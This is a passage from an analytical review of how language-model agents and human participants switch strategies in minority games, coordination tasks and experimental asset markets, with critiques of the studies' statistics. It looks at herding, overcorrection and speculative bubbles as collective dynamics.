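The design of the agents suggests a simpler explanation. The language models did not reason about the game. Each received a string of past demand figures and predicted the next number, and outside code converted this into P, the probability that demand would be within capacity. An agent with disposition p then tried to use the resource with probability

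p × P + (1 − p) × (1 − P)

An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. In the fourth and fifth levels, the seven starting dispositions were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they added up to 3.5. If all the models make the same forecast, expected demand is 3.5 × P + 3.5 × (1 − P), which equals 3.5 for any forecast P. Opposite dispositions cancel out, so about half of the agents try to use the resource whether it has room for one or for six. Johnson reports that demand stayed around 3 to 4 even when the capacity was higher.

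A comparison between two kinds of coin toss is enough to produce the crossover:

| Capacity | Overload if each of 7 agents tries with probability C/7 | Overload if each tries with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The first column shows Johnson's first level. The second column involves no language models, learning or groups, yet it is worse than the first up to a capacity of 3 and better from 4 on. At a capacity of 1, it is also close to 91.5%, the only exact overload rate that Johnson's main text gives for the fifth level.

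The comparison was also unequal. The first level won under scarcity because Johnson built the ratio C/N into it, while the other agents never learned the capacity or the population size. For a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations, Johnson recommends running "identical cheap firmware" in the cars. That would work only if the firmware had the ratio of stations to cars, and a more sophisticated agent could use the same information.

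The agents also adapted only minimally. Johnson describes an agent changing its disposition by "some small random amount", which is very different from switching to whatever has recently done best. The groups came from extra code that rewarded loyalty between agents with similar dispositions. Johnson acknowledges that it is an open question whether agents would form such groups on their own.

With 15 agents, the grouping code reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 6 and increased it by 8.9 points at a capacity of 10. Johnson's explanation is that opposing groups limit the size of any one herd. Seven agents that move as one contribute 7² = 49 to the variance of demand, while independent groups of three, three and one contribute 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. The smaller swings helped when capacity was scarce, but when it was plentiful, the groups still produced larger swings than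 ungrouped agents did.

Some agents scored well during the worst failures. At a capacity of 1, those that followed their model's forecast won 84% of rounds at the fifth level. Their models were presumably predicting an overload, so these agents won mostly by holding back. Holding back during an overload counts as a win under the scoring rule, but a car that never charges would not benefit.

### Larger models that ask too often

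*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested commercial language models in a similar game. The agents knew the capacity and the number of players, saw the attendance in the last 5 to 10 rounds, and explained their choices. With four agents and a capacity of 2, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8%. Four agents choosing by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

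Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents reason alike and so make the same move at the same time, a pattern called *herding*. But herding alone cannot explain the larger models' result. An overload takes at least three requests, so if average demand equalled the capacity of 2, overloads could happen in at most two-thirds of rounds, however closely the agents' choices were correlated. The larger models' overload rate was 72.5%, which means their average demand was at least 2.18 and exceeded capacity. Four independent agents would produce the same overload rate if each asked 74% of the time, and the smaller models' rate if each asked 64% of the time.

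Other runs in the same study, in which three agents with the same personality prompt shared a capacity of 1, also point to excessive demand. Overload ranged from 25% for agents told to be cautious to 81% for trend followers and 89% for optimists. Even agents told to do the opposite of most people reached 70%. Yet the correlations between agents were weak. Mori and Johnson's measure of diversity, which would be 3 for three uncorrelated agents, was 2.95 for the trend followers and 2.98 for the optimists. The optimists asked about 90% of the time, rather than surging together in some rounds and holding back in others. Because all three asked so often, they could overload the resource without moving together.

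Coin tossing is also a demanding benchmark because the scoring rule does not reward it. Under that rule, an agent gains a point by asking when there is room or by staying away during an overload. Suppose three of the four agents ask. If one of them had stayed away, demand would have been 2, with no overload, and it would still have lost a point, so none of the three can do better by changing its own choice. In the equilibrium where all four agents randomise in the same way, each asks 65% of the time, which overloads the resource in 57% of rounds. By that standard, the smaller models behaved much as self-interested players would, and only the larger ones asked too often. Mori and Johnson make the related point that, with three agents and a capacity of 1, maximising the number of winners nearly doubles the overload rate compared with matching demand to capacity.

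The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence. The 43 runs varied personality prompts and randomisation methods as well as model size, and Mori and Johnson warn that these differences may have affected the result. They give no confidence intervals for the two overload rates. Two of their figures also cannot both be right if they describe the same runs. At 72.5% overload, the average agent must have made a request in an overloaded round at least 54% of the time, but Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with larger models in a cluster where the average was 21%.

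These results show no sign of fast switching, because the overload persisted. If the agents had all moved to whichever choice had just won, the resource would have alternated between overload and disuse. The agents behaved more like the warned commuters in Ezaki and colleagues' study, who crowded onto one road and stayed there.

### When competitors run the same model

Correlation between agents is easier to see in a study that mixed two models in one population. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) had 11 agents play the minority game with a memory of three rounds. Some ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest ran the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The aim was to find out how much the stronger model helped as more agents used it.

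Their theory starts with the weaker agents, who lean slightly towards one side after any given history. Call that side A, and suppose that each weaker agent chooses it with probability ½ + ε. A stronger agent notices the lean and chooses B with probability q. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the average vote is 2ε among weaker agents and −(2q − 1) among stronger ones. When a share f of the population runs the stronger model, the average vote overall is

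2ε × (1 − f) − (2q − 1) × f

As long as this is positive, A is usually the crowded side and the stronger agents win. It reaches zero at

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Above this share, the agents trying to avoid the crowd form a crowd themselves. The threshold is lower for a more reliable model, because its users agree more often. Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 from games between weaker agents only, and q at 0.737 from games with a single stronger agent. These values give a threshold of 0.14, which would fall to 0.07 if q were 1.

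What happens past the threshold depends on whether the stronger agents allow for one another. If they ignore one another and herd, they lose to the weaker agents. If they divide themselves between the two sides as well as possible, they keep an advantage of 2ε/f in a large population, which shrinks as f grows but stays positive. Chong and colleagues calculated what each case would look like with 11 players. They also considered a third, in which the stronger agents share a rule that has nothing to do with the crowd's lean. The table gives the stronger model's advantage in points per round:

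| Stronger agents (share) | Measured | Herding | Sharing both sides | Shared rule that ignores the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.09) | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 2 (0.18) | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| 3 (0.27) | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| 6 (0.55) | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.28 |

The stronger agents' measured advantage disappeared at a share of about 0.13, close to the predicted threshold, and was a clear loss by 0.55. But a share of 0.13 is 1.4 agents out of 11, so the figure is interpolated between games with one stronger agent and games with two. Each row is based on only two or three runs of 50 counted rounds. The advantage of +0.11 for a lone stronger agent has a standard error of 0.13, so it may not exist. The prediction is just as imprecise, with a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.25. It also depends on a lean among the weaker agents that is barely distinguishable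 from zero, and without that lean there would be no threshold.

The reversal at 0.55 is more convincing, but it is little evidence of how well the stronger model predicts its opponents' choices. Six agents are a majority of 11, so if all six follow the same rule, they lose whichever side it picks. This is why the loss in the last column of the table is nearly the same as the loss from herding. Chong and colleagues therefore say there is only weak evidence that the stronger model predicts the crowd's choices.

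The pilot shows agents reasoning alike. In the mixed games, the choices of any two stronger agents had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25, while the weaker agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. In games between weaker agents only, σ²/N was 1.00 and each agent lost 0.26 points per round, almost exactly what coin tossing would give. When all 11 agents ran the stronger model, σ²/N rose to 2.59 and the loss to 0.40. Strategy switching need not be the cause. A fixed response to the shared history would be enough to produce this result, and the theory assumes that agents do not adapt at all.

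Giving each agent a private random number was meant to make identical agents act differently. It reduced the correlation between six stronger agents from 0.25 to 0.09, but they still scored 0.24 points per round less than the weaker ones in the single run. Few agents used the number like a coin flip to make their choice. The weaker agents mentioned it in 88% of their explanations, but their choices matched the obvious rule of choosing A when the number was below one half only 52% of the time.

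A modest correlation matters more as the population grows. When all 11 agents ran the stronger model, their choices had a correlation of 0.16, which accounts for the σ²/N of 2.59. If 1,001 agents had the same correlation, σ²/N would be about 161. Each side would then typically be about 200 agents away from an even split, compared with 16 if every agent chose by coin toss. Nobody has run the game at that size, and the correlation might well be different there. With 11 agents, the correlation was lower when all of them ran the stronger model than when only some did.

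## How fast do people and language models switch in practice?

The models predict volatility only above a critical switching speed, so it matters how fast real agents switch. Researchers measure switching speed either by β or by the *switch rate*, the share of agents that change their choice from one round to the next. The two measures can differ because agents that change at random have a high switch rate but a low β.

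### People in the laboratory

Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra (2018), in *A laboratory experiment on the heuristic switching model*, ran the first laboratory test of Brock and Hommes's model. Eighty people, mostly economics and finance students in Sydney, chose repeatedly between two investments in groups of ten. Option A stood for a costly rule that steadies the market, and option B for a cheap rule that unsettles it. Participants saw the past profits of both options, but not the hidden variable x that determined them:

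xₜ = 2.1 × (share choosing B) × xₜ₋₁ + a small random shock

Here x represents a price's deviation from its fundamental value. Option B earned C more than option A when x was zero, and A earned more than B when x² exceeded C. Each participant played 40 periods with C = 8 and 40 with C = 0.1, in newly mixed groups.

Apart from the shocks, x grows whenever more than 48% of the group (1/2.1) choose B. If participants follow the logit rule with a moderate β, x settles at the level where 48% choose B. If they also have no bias towards either option, a small deviation from that level is multiplied each period by about 1 − 1.05 × (βC + 0.1). When βC exceeds 1.81, this factor falls below −1 and x swings instead of settling. At a high β, x repeatedly builds up and crashes.

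With the low cost, x fluctuated a little around a positive level, as the model predicts. With the high cost, all eight groups went through two or three bubbles and crashes in the first 20 periods or so. The bubbles and crashes then stopped, although x remained much more variable than with the low cost.

| | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost C | 0.1 | 8 |
| Critical β (1.81 / C) | 18.1 | 0.23 |
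| Estimated β, all groups together | 5.71 | 0.12 |
| Range across the eight groups | 2.36 to 11.35 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Estimated β × C | 0.57 | 0.96 |

The estimated β was about 50 times lower with the high cost, and Anufriev and colleagues conclude that people become less sensitive to profit when their environment is unstable. But most of this difference comes from the units. If x is measured in multiples of √C, the model without shocks depends only on βC, as in the cobweb market, and βC was slightly higher with the high cost. The estimates imply that 67% of participants would choose option B when its advantage was 8 in the high-cost condition, and 61% would choose it when its advantage was 0.1 in the low-cost condition.

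Anufriev and colleagues considered a similar explanation and set it aside because the average profit gap was about the same in both conditions. But those averages are close to zero because positive and negative gaps cancel. Judging by how widely x varied, the typical gap was roughly 50 times larger in the high-cost condition.

An additional treatment gives better evidence that people adapt, because the cost stayed at 8 throughout. Two groups of 33 people played for 60 periods. In both groups, the β estimated from the first ten periods was above the critical value. The estimate was below that value when the data covered 20 periods, and it kept falling, to 0.15 and 0.16 over the full 60. The standard deviation of the profit gap also fell, from about 5 in the first 20 periods to about 3 in the last 20. Both changes make players less likely to choose the better option, so the units cannot explain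 the result here.

This probably happened because past profits predicted future profits badly, and participants learned to give them less weight. That made profits less volatile. The experiment was too short to show whether people would start chasing profits again after a long calm, which restarts the bursts in the cobweb market.

Participants' choices were still far from steady at the end. In some periods, around half of a group of 33 changed options. The share choosing B had a standard deviation of 0.18 in one group and 0.21 in the other, compared with 0.09 for independent coin tosses. People were still moving together, even though the model's steady state was stable at their estimated β.

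### Estimates from market data

Researchers can see who uses which rule in a laboratory, but with market data they usually have to infer it from prices. In *Behavioral heterogeneity in stock prices*, Boswijk, Hommes and Manzan (2007) fitted a switching model to annual US stock prices from 1871 to 2003. All the traders in the model know the fundamental value but disagree about how long deviations from it will last. In *Booms, busts and behavioural heterogeneity in stock prices*, Hommes and in 't Veld (2017) estimated a model with the same kind of disagreement.

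Boswijk and colleagues' estimate of β was not statistically significant, and Anufriev and colleagues note that several other studies had the same problem. Significant estimates vary widely. Goldbaum and Mizrach (2008) studied how investors divided money between mutual funds, and obtained 0.9, 1.9 or 6.53 depending on how risk-averse they assumed investors to be. Cornea-Madeira, Hommes and Massaro (2017) used US macroeconomic data and obtained values from 1.99 to 9.26, depending on the forecasting rule they gave to fundamentalists.

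β is hard to estimate because researchers have to estimate the rules at the same time. A price that returns slowly to its fundamental value could mean that traders switch slowly, or that they switch quickly between rules that both expect a slow return. If the two rules make similar forecasts, the mix of traders hardly affects the price, so the price contains little information about β. Brock and colleagues proved for the cobweb market that prices alone may not even reveal whether agents are switching.

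The logit formula also makes a large β hard to estimate, because the share of traders using the better rule levels off as β rises. If the fitness gap is usually about 1, the better rule attracts 99.3% of traders at β = 5 and 99.995% at β = 10. Prices would be almost identical in the two cases, so a researcher could establish that β is large but not how large. A statistically insignificant estimate of β is therefore poor evidence that traders don't switch.

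The published values are also hard to compare because their units differ. A β of 2 would be well above the critical value in the cobweb example and far below it in the share market with optimists and pessimists. In 2017, ter Ellen, Hommes and Zwinkels tried to solve this problem by basing switching on relative profit differences, but their estimates still differed between markets. Researchers can judge stability from an estimate only by comparing it with the critical value of the same fitted model. The estimate also applies only to the timescale of the data, so researchers cannot use annual prices to measure how fast traders change strategies within a day.

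### Language models that overcorrect

Studies of language models mostly report switch rates or the size of responses, not β. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares language models with people in a game for 2 to 17 players. Each player submits a number, and the group tries to make the sum match a hidden target within 15 rounds. Players cannot communicate or see each other's numbers. After each round they learn either whether the sum was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was. The human results came from a 2011 experiment, and the models were versions of DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama that are now well behind the best available.

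For groups that knew the exact error, Maini and colleagues fitted a line to how much the sum changed in response. A slope of −1 would remove the whole error in one round. People averaged −0.77, so they corrected too little, and language models averaged −1.39, so they corrected too much. An error of 20 would become 4.7 and then 1.1 at the human slope, and −7.7 and then 3.0 at the models' slope. The models' swings still die out, because a constant slope produces growing swings only if it is steeper than −2.

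Some groups did much worse than this average. In groups of 10 to 17, Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that reasoned step by step solved none of their 20 games with exact feedback and finished an average of 147 away from the target. Large groups are difficult because every player corrects the same error. If each of 17 players changes its number by more than 12% of the error, the group's slope is steeper than −2.

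People partly avoided this problem by leaving the correction to others. In games with exact feedback, 19% of human players in the largest groups kept the same number throughout, compared with 4% in the smallest groups. No language model did so in any condition. The models' switching rate was often close to 100% early in a game, and it fell much less than people's did as the game went on.

However, a player can change its number without changing its strategy. A player that always corrects 5% of the error submits a new number in most rounds while following a single rule. The slope is therefore a better counterpart to β than the switch rate, because it measures the strength of the response.

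In groups of two or three that learned only the direction of the error, DeepSeek-V3 agents that reasoned step by step were faster than people, needing an average of 6.7 rounds compared with 9.3. Exact feedback cut the average to 4.3 rounds for people and 5.4 for the DeepSeek agents, but it made several other models slower. Mixing different models in one group did not help, and mixed groups of four or more players solved none of their games with exact feedback.

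With exact feedback, people also solved each successive game about 0.6 rounds faster. Most of the models showed no clear improvement, even though their prompts contained the results of all earlier games. The participants in Sydney became less reactive after experiencing volatility, but the models did not reliably learn to do the same.

Training can reduce this reactivity. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding it for keeping its number and giving a coherent reason. The probability of keeping the number rose from near 0 to near 100%. Groups often did best when this probability was intermediate, because a group in which nobody moves cannot correct its error. Prompting other models to develop a consistent role and react less when the group overshot had no systematic benefit.

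### How the agents read the history

Goodyear and colleagues compared ways of presenting an agent's history by having 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes for 40 rounds, using a design from an earlier experiment with people. In one game the two routes were identical, so the equilibrium was an even split. In a typical round, only about 15% of agents took the less crowded route when they read the full transcript, compared with about 40% when they read a summary. The second figure is almost exactly what would result if each agent tossed a coin.

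The summary still listed the result of every round and mainly left out the agents' own earlier reasoning, so the steadier play did not come from withholding results. Goodyear and colleagues read the agents' explanations informally and noticed that agents given the full transcript often based their decision only on the latest round. If they are right, an agent's effective memory can be much shorter than the history in its prompt.

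Showing agents regret instead of payoffs had mixed effects in this game. It helped more clearly in a second game with a third route that was never slower than the other two. On average, 4.7 of the 18 agents took that route when they read full transcripts with payoffs and everyone's choices, compared with 17.7 when they read summaries of their own choices and regret. The human average was 14.8.

The wording of an observation can determine how a population of agents behaves. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle. At each of 100 steps, an agent read where the others were relative to itself and chose to advance, stay or move back. Some agents read six summary numbers, and others read a histogram with 24 bins. The starting positions and rules of motion were the same in both cases.

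Agents running on a small GPT-5.4 model gathered in one place in all 12 runs with summary numbers and in none of the 24 runs with histograms. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents showed the opposite pattern when each move was large, gathering in all 12 histogram runs and in none of the six runs with summary numbers. With smaller moves, the Claude agents gathered in seven of 12 histogram runs and in none with summary numbers.

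The summary numbers contain less detail than the histograms, so this contrast involves information as well as wording. To separate the two, Ezaki and colleagues held 48 states fixed and showed each one to the GPT model in different forms. They measured the difference between two sets of action probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Responses to two histograms with the same contents but different labels differed by 0.29, compared with about 0.09 when the same prompt was repeated. Adding irrelevant text to the summary numbers changed the responses by 0.41. They did not test whether such changes in presentation alone would make a whole population gather or scatter.

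The experiment shows that a programmer can change the agents' response rule, which theorists usually write as a formula, by rewording the description of the same state. These agents had no goal, payoffs or memory, so they were not looking for a better strategy, and gathering was neither a success nor a failure.

### Switching on every move

The highest switch rates come from games with only two players. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents running the same model played ten rounds of each of four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, under six descriptions of the situation. When agents could not send messages, 91.5% of the Qwen agents and 83.2% of the Granite agents changed their action in every round after the first.

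This switching was not a reaction to payoffs. In the game Harmony, action A always earns more than action B, by 4 points if the partner plays A and by 3 if the partner plays B. An agent following the logit rule with a positive β would therefore choose A more than half of the time and usually stay with it. Qwen agents changed action 99.8% of the time. In most pairs that alternated perfectly, both agents played A, then both played B. They left A just after its advantage had been 4 points and returned just after it had been 3, so a logit rule fitted to their choices would have a negative β.

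Random choice cannot produce this pattern either, because an agent that chooses A with a fixed probability p changes action with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend not to repeat their last output, but they did not test this by varying how the history was presented. Not all small models switch this often. In Harmony, Gemma agents changed action only 13.4% of the time.

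In a second condition, each agent sent its partner one sentence before every round. The messages were not binding and did not affect payoffs, so game theorists call them *cheap talk*. Across all models, games and descriptions, the average switch rate fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. It fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Agents also played A more often and earned between 0.4 and 1.0 points more per round. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and significantly increased it in five, all of which described the game as a social or team situation.

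The content of the messages explains only part of this. Lorè and colleagues took histories from the games with messages and replaced only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced the expected switch rate by 13 points compared with no message, but unrelated text also reduced it by 7. For Granite, the latest message made almost no difference, so its large overall drop probably came from earlier messages and the steadier histories that had built up. For Gemma, whether a selfish or a cooperative message led to steadier play depended on whether the partner had just played A or B. The difference between the two messages was 12 points in one case and 24 in the other.

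### Changing trading style

Trading agents most closely resemble the traders in Brock and Hommes's share market. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* ran 32 agents through the 2024 US stock market, where they traded five real stocks. Every ten trading days, each agent could switch between fundamental and technical trading after seeing its own profit, the other style's average profit and the number of agents using each style.

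The study tested whether agents followed four motives from behavioural finance. For each motive, half the agents had a personality prompt describing it and half had a neutral prompt. Prompts about loss aversion, which should make traders stick with a style after losses, had the expected effect in all four models. Prompts about joining the majority worked only in Qwen, and prompts about matching the profits of the other style worked only in GPT-4o-mini. No model reliably moved towards fundamental trading when prices were far from estimated value.

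The results for Qwen and GPT-4o-mini are weak, because both had p-values of 0.04 and 16 tests would produce about one result below 0.05 by chance if no prompt had any effect. Simple rule-based traders passed all four tests, so the method could detect these motives when they were present.

The test about matching the other style's profits comes closest to measuring β. Its mostly negative result suggests that telling an agent to care more about relative performance doesn't reliably raise its β. But the study compared prompted agents with neutral ones, so it did not measure how strongly either group responded to profit. The agents also traded at historical prices, so their switching could not feed back into the market.

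### Can a single β describe a language model?

A single β works reasonably well for the people in Sydney. The logit rule fitted all 16 groups of ten, and β was positive and significant in each. Even there, the fit needed a second parameter for bias towards one option, and β fell with experience.

The logit rule leaves out some of the behaviour that matters most in language models. One remedy is to add a term for the agent's last choice:

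log-odds of choosing A = α + β × (fitness of A − fitness of B) + κ × (last choice)

The last choice counts as +1 for A and −1 for B, and α is a fixed bias. A positive κ represents inertia and a negative κ a tendency to alternate. If we ignore payoffs and bias, Qwen's average switch rate of 94% without messages corresponds to a κ of about −2.8, and its rate of 11% with messages to about +2.1. A researcher who fitted only β would mistake this change in habit for a change in how the agents respond to profit.

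Even with added terms, the parameters depend on how the agent is set up. The same language model can respond differently to a transcript than to a summary, or to the same histogram with new labels. An estimate therefore holds only for a particular combination of model, prompt, memory and communication, and has to be repeated when any of these changes. This is a practical problem for anyone running such agents, because a software update could move a population past its critical point even if the language model stayed the same.

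The strength of the response may not be enough to predict the outcome, even when everything else is fixed. Ezaki and colleagues measured how strongly agents on the circle moved towards a cluster of others. Claude agents reading the summary numbers clearly tended to move towards the cluster, yet they never gathered. Their response was also shifted by about 37 degrees, so they did not aim directly at it. Ezaki and colleagues consider this shift a possible explanation but have not shown that it prevented gathering.

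They also tried replacing the GPT model with formulas fitted to predict its action probabilities from 15 or 39 features of the state. The formulas predicted responses to artificial states well, but only the formula for summary numbers had enough training data resembling the states that real populations reached. A revised version still did not improve every prediction about new runs. Measuring agents one at a time can therefore miss the situations that they create together, so a useful estimate needs data from interacting populations.

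## Do simulated asset markets of AI agents become unstable?

Simulated asset markets of AI agents can become unstable even without outside news, depending on which models take part and what the market rewards. The clearest evidence comes from Saxena and colleagues, who tested 15 language models in a type of laboratory market where human traders had formed large bubbles in earlier experiments. Most of the models either formed bubbles in every run or never did. A mixture of six models formed them in about half of its runs.

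### The forecasting market

The design comes from *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008), by Cars Hommes and three co-authors. Six participants advise pension funds for 50 periods, and their only task is to forecast the price of a share. In period t they know prices up to t − 1 and forecast the price in t + 1. The price in period t is the average of these forecasts plus 3, all divided by 1.05. Participants do not see this equation or each other's forecasts, but they know the average dividend and the interest rate, so they can calculate the fundamental price of 60. The equation contains no news or random shocks, so only the forecasts can move the price.

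Each participant earns 1300 − (1300/49) × error² points per period, or nothing if the forecast error is 7 or more. Earnings therefore depend on how accurately a participant forecasts the price, not on what the share is worth. In a bubble, an agent that keeps forecasting 60 earns nothing once the price reaches 67. The cutoff stays at 7 as the price rises, so at a price of 500 a forecast must be within 1.4% of the price to earn anything.

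Forecasts cannot exceed 1000, which limits the price to about 955. Participants discover the cap only if they try to enter a higher forecast. Saxena and colleagues counted a run as a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times its fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. A looser test, an average price above 120, classified the runs almost identically.

The price can easily move away from 60 when participants extrapolate its latest change. Suppose every participant forecasts the last known price plus g times its latest change. Deviations from 60 grow if g is above 1.05 and die out if it is below, so they die out when participants add the change once (g = 1). But participants are forecasting two periods past the last known price, so a straight-line extrapolation adds the change twice (g = 2). If all six participants do this, a move from 60 to 61 takes the price past 300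 eight periods later.

In the 2008 experiment, people formed very large bubbles in five of the six groups. *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments* (Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans, 2018) repeated the design with minor changes, using 13 groups of six and six groups of about 100. Both group sizes produced some stable markets and some huge bubbles, and average prices did not differ significantly between them. Bubbles can therefore form even when no participant has much influence on the price. A model in which participants switch between rules fitted the data well, and a strong trend-following rule dominated while bubbles grew.

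### Fifteen models on their own

Saxena and colleagues first filled each market with six copies of the same model. Five of the 15 models formed bubbles:

| | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods from start to peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
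| o3 | 6 of 6 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| People | 5 of 6 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |

GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at or very near 60. The other seven models formed no bubbles, but at least 79% of their agents made systematically biased forecasts.

Most of the bubbles grew significantly faster than the 5% per period that rational expectations would allow, which indicates that agents were extrapolating a trend. The exception was o3, whose bubbles grew significantly faster than 5% in only one of six runs.

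Saxena and colleagues found that bubbles came from models of middling capability that extrapolated trends aggressively. Weaker models did not project the trend steeply enough to cause bubbles, and the strongest ones calculated the fundamental price and forecast that. The pattern is loose because it rests on only 15 models, but two experiments on Qwen3-14B support part of it. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the model formed no bubbles in 40 runs. When the researchers kept reasoning off but asked the model to consider curved trends, such as exponential growth, it formed bubbles in 52% of 40 runs. Reasoning can therefore create instability when a model uses it to project a trend.

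Language models also extrapolate too much outside this laboratory market. In *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave models the past returns of individual stocks. Such returns tend to reverse, but the models forecast that trends would continue, and prompting did little to correct the error.

The limit on forecasts probably stopped most of these bubbles from growing further, since the peaks for OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B and o3-mini were close to the highest possible price of 955. In Brock and Hommes's 1998 switching model, by contrast, traders end a bubble themselves by abandoning the trend. The agents in the experiment produced the rise themselves, but they might not have produced the crash without the limit. Similarly, Hommes and colleagues note that the largest human bubbles stopped only when participants reached the limit.

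### Six models together

Saxena and colleagues then built a market with one agent from each of six models. Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think always formed bubbles on their own, while R1-Llama, Gemma, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini never did. In 50 runs with the same set-up, the results were:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Bubble, with most volatility in the first half | 30% |
| Bubble, with most volatility in the second half | 12% |
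| Bubble, with high volatility in both halves | 10% |
| No bubble, but some volatility | 18% |
| No bubble and little volatility | 30% |

Bubbles formed in 26 of the 50 runs (52%), but given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 38% to 66%. In six runs, a bubble formed even after 25 periods of fairly calm prices.

The two bubble-forming models could hardly have done this alone. If the other four agents had kept forecasting 60, both would have had to forecast more than 816 to lift the price above 300. Straight-line extrapolation makes the price unstable only if at least four of the six agents do it. Even with only Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini still forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above about 660. Saxena and colleagues observed prices well above that, so at least one of these two models must have stopped forecasting the fundamental price.

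Gemma and R1-Llama may not have changed strategy, because a fixed rule can produce very different forecasts when its inputs change. For example, an agent that always forecasts slightly more than the last price could be steady among copies of itself and still follow other agents into a bubble.

The variation between runs is not evidence of chaos, because chaos requires a deterministic rule and these agents chose their answers partly at random. Two runs could therefore diverge without any sensitivity to the starting point. Even at the lowest randomness setting tested, bubbles formed in 11 of 20 runs, so reducing the randomness did not make the outcome predictable. The market may have two lasting patterns, as in the share-market model with two attractors, with small differences early in a run determining which one it settles into. Saxena and colleagues did not test this.

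It is also unclear how common such unpredictable markets are. Saxena and colleagues studied only one mixture of six different models. When they combined five Qwen3-14B agents with one agent from another model, a bubble formed in every run.

### Leaving the fundamental price

These markets with a Qwen majority provide the best evidence of strategy switching. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash began by forecasting 60, earned little as the price rose, and switched to trend following. The change resembles switching in the 1998 model. It also makes sense for each agent, since a forecast of 60 is wrong when five other agents are pushing the price up.

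The two models switched strategies in different ways. According to its written justifications, GPT-5 Mini first blended the fundamental price with the trend and only later relied on the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to predict what the other agents would forecast and based its own forecast on that. Over 15 runs, Gemini earned an average of 535.5 points per period, compared with 320.1 for GPT-5 Mini. The Qwen agents earned slightly less alongside Gemini (387.9) than alongside GPT-5 Mini (405.8).

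The sixth agent also affected the shape of the bubble:

| Market | Periods from start to peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen3-14B and one Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Six Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Five Qwen3-14B and one GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini amplified volatility while GPT-5 Mini dampened it, but the figures support a narrower reading. With Gemini as the sixth agent, the bubble rose only slightly faster than with a sixth Qwen agent, but it collapsed much sooner. GPT-5 Mini slowed the rise by almost three periods but did not prevent the bubble. Neither comparison shows that the sixth agent changed the peak price.

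Gemini's higher earnings may not come from better reasoning alone. It sometimes mentioned the price equation, which its instructions did not contain, so it had probably learned about the experiment in training. When Saxena and colleagues showed the models the instructions and asked for the source, o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 identified the original study. None of the models could report how high the bubbles had gone, and Qwen3-14B showed no knowledge of the study. Prior knowledge therefore does not explain why Qwen formed bubbles, but it may have helped Gemini exploit them.

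The study does not estimate β for these agents, so we cannot tell whether they switched faster than some critical value. A single fixed instruction, such as "forecast 60 unless the price is moving away from it", could produce the same forecasts as a change of strategy. Newer models have since replaced all 15 models tested. The newer ones may well calculate the fundamental price when alone, as the strongest of the 15 did, but the results for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash show that this does not predict what a model does among trend followers.

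### Why other studies found calmer markets

Earlier experiments suggested that language models would make markets calmer than people do. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran markets in which agents traded shares over 30 periods. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, cash earned 5%, and each share paid out 14 at the end, which was also its fundamental price. The researchers ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of that model trading in each, and 19 markets with people.

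They measured the mean squared difference between the price and 14. Its square root gives a typical deviation:

| Traders | Typical deviation from 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People (average price path) | 20.7 |

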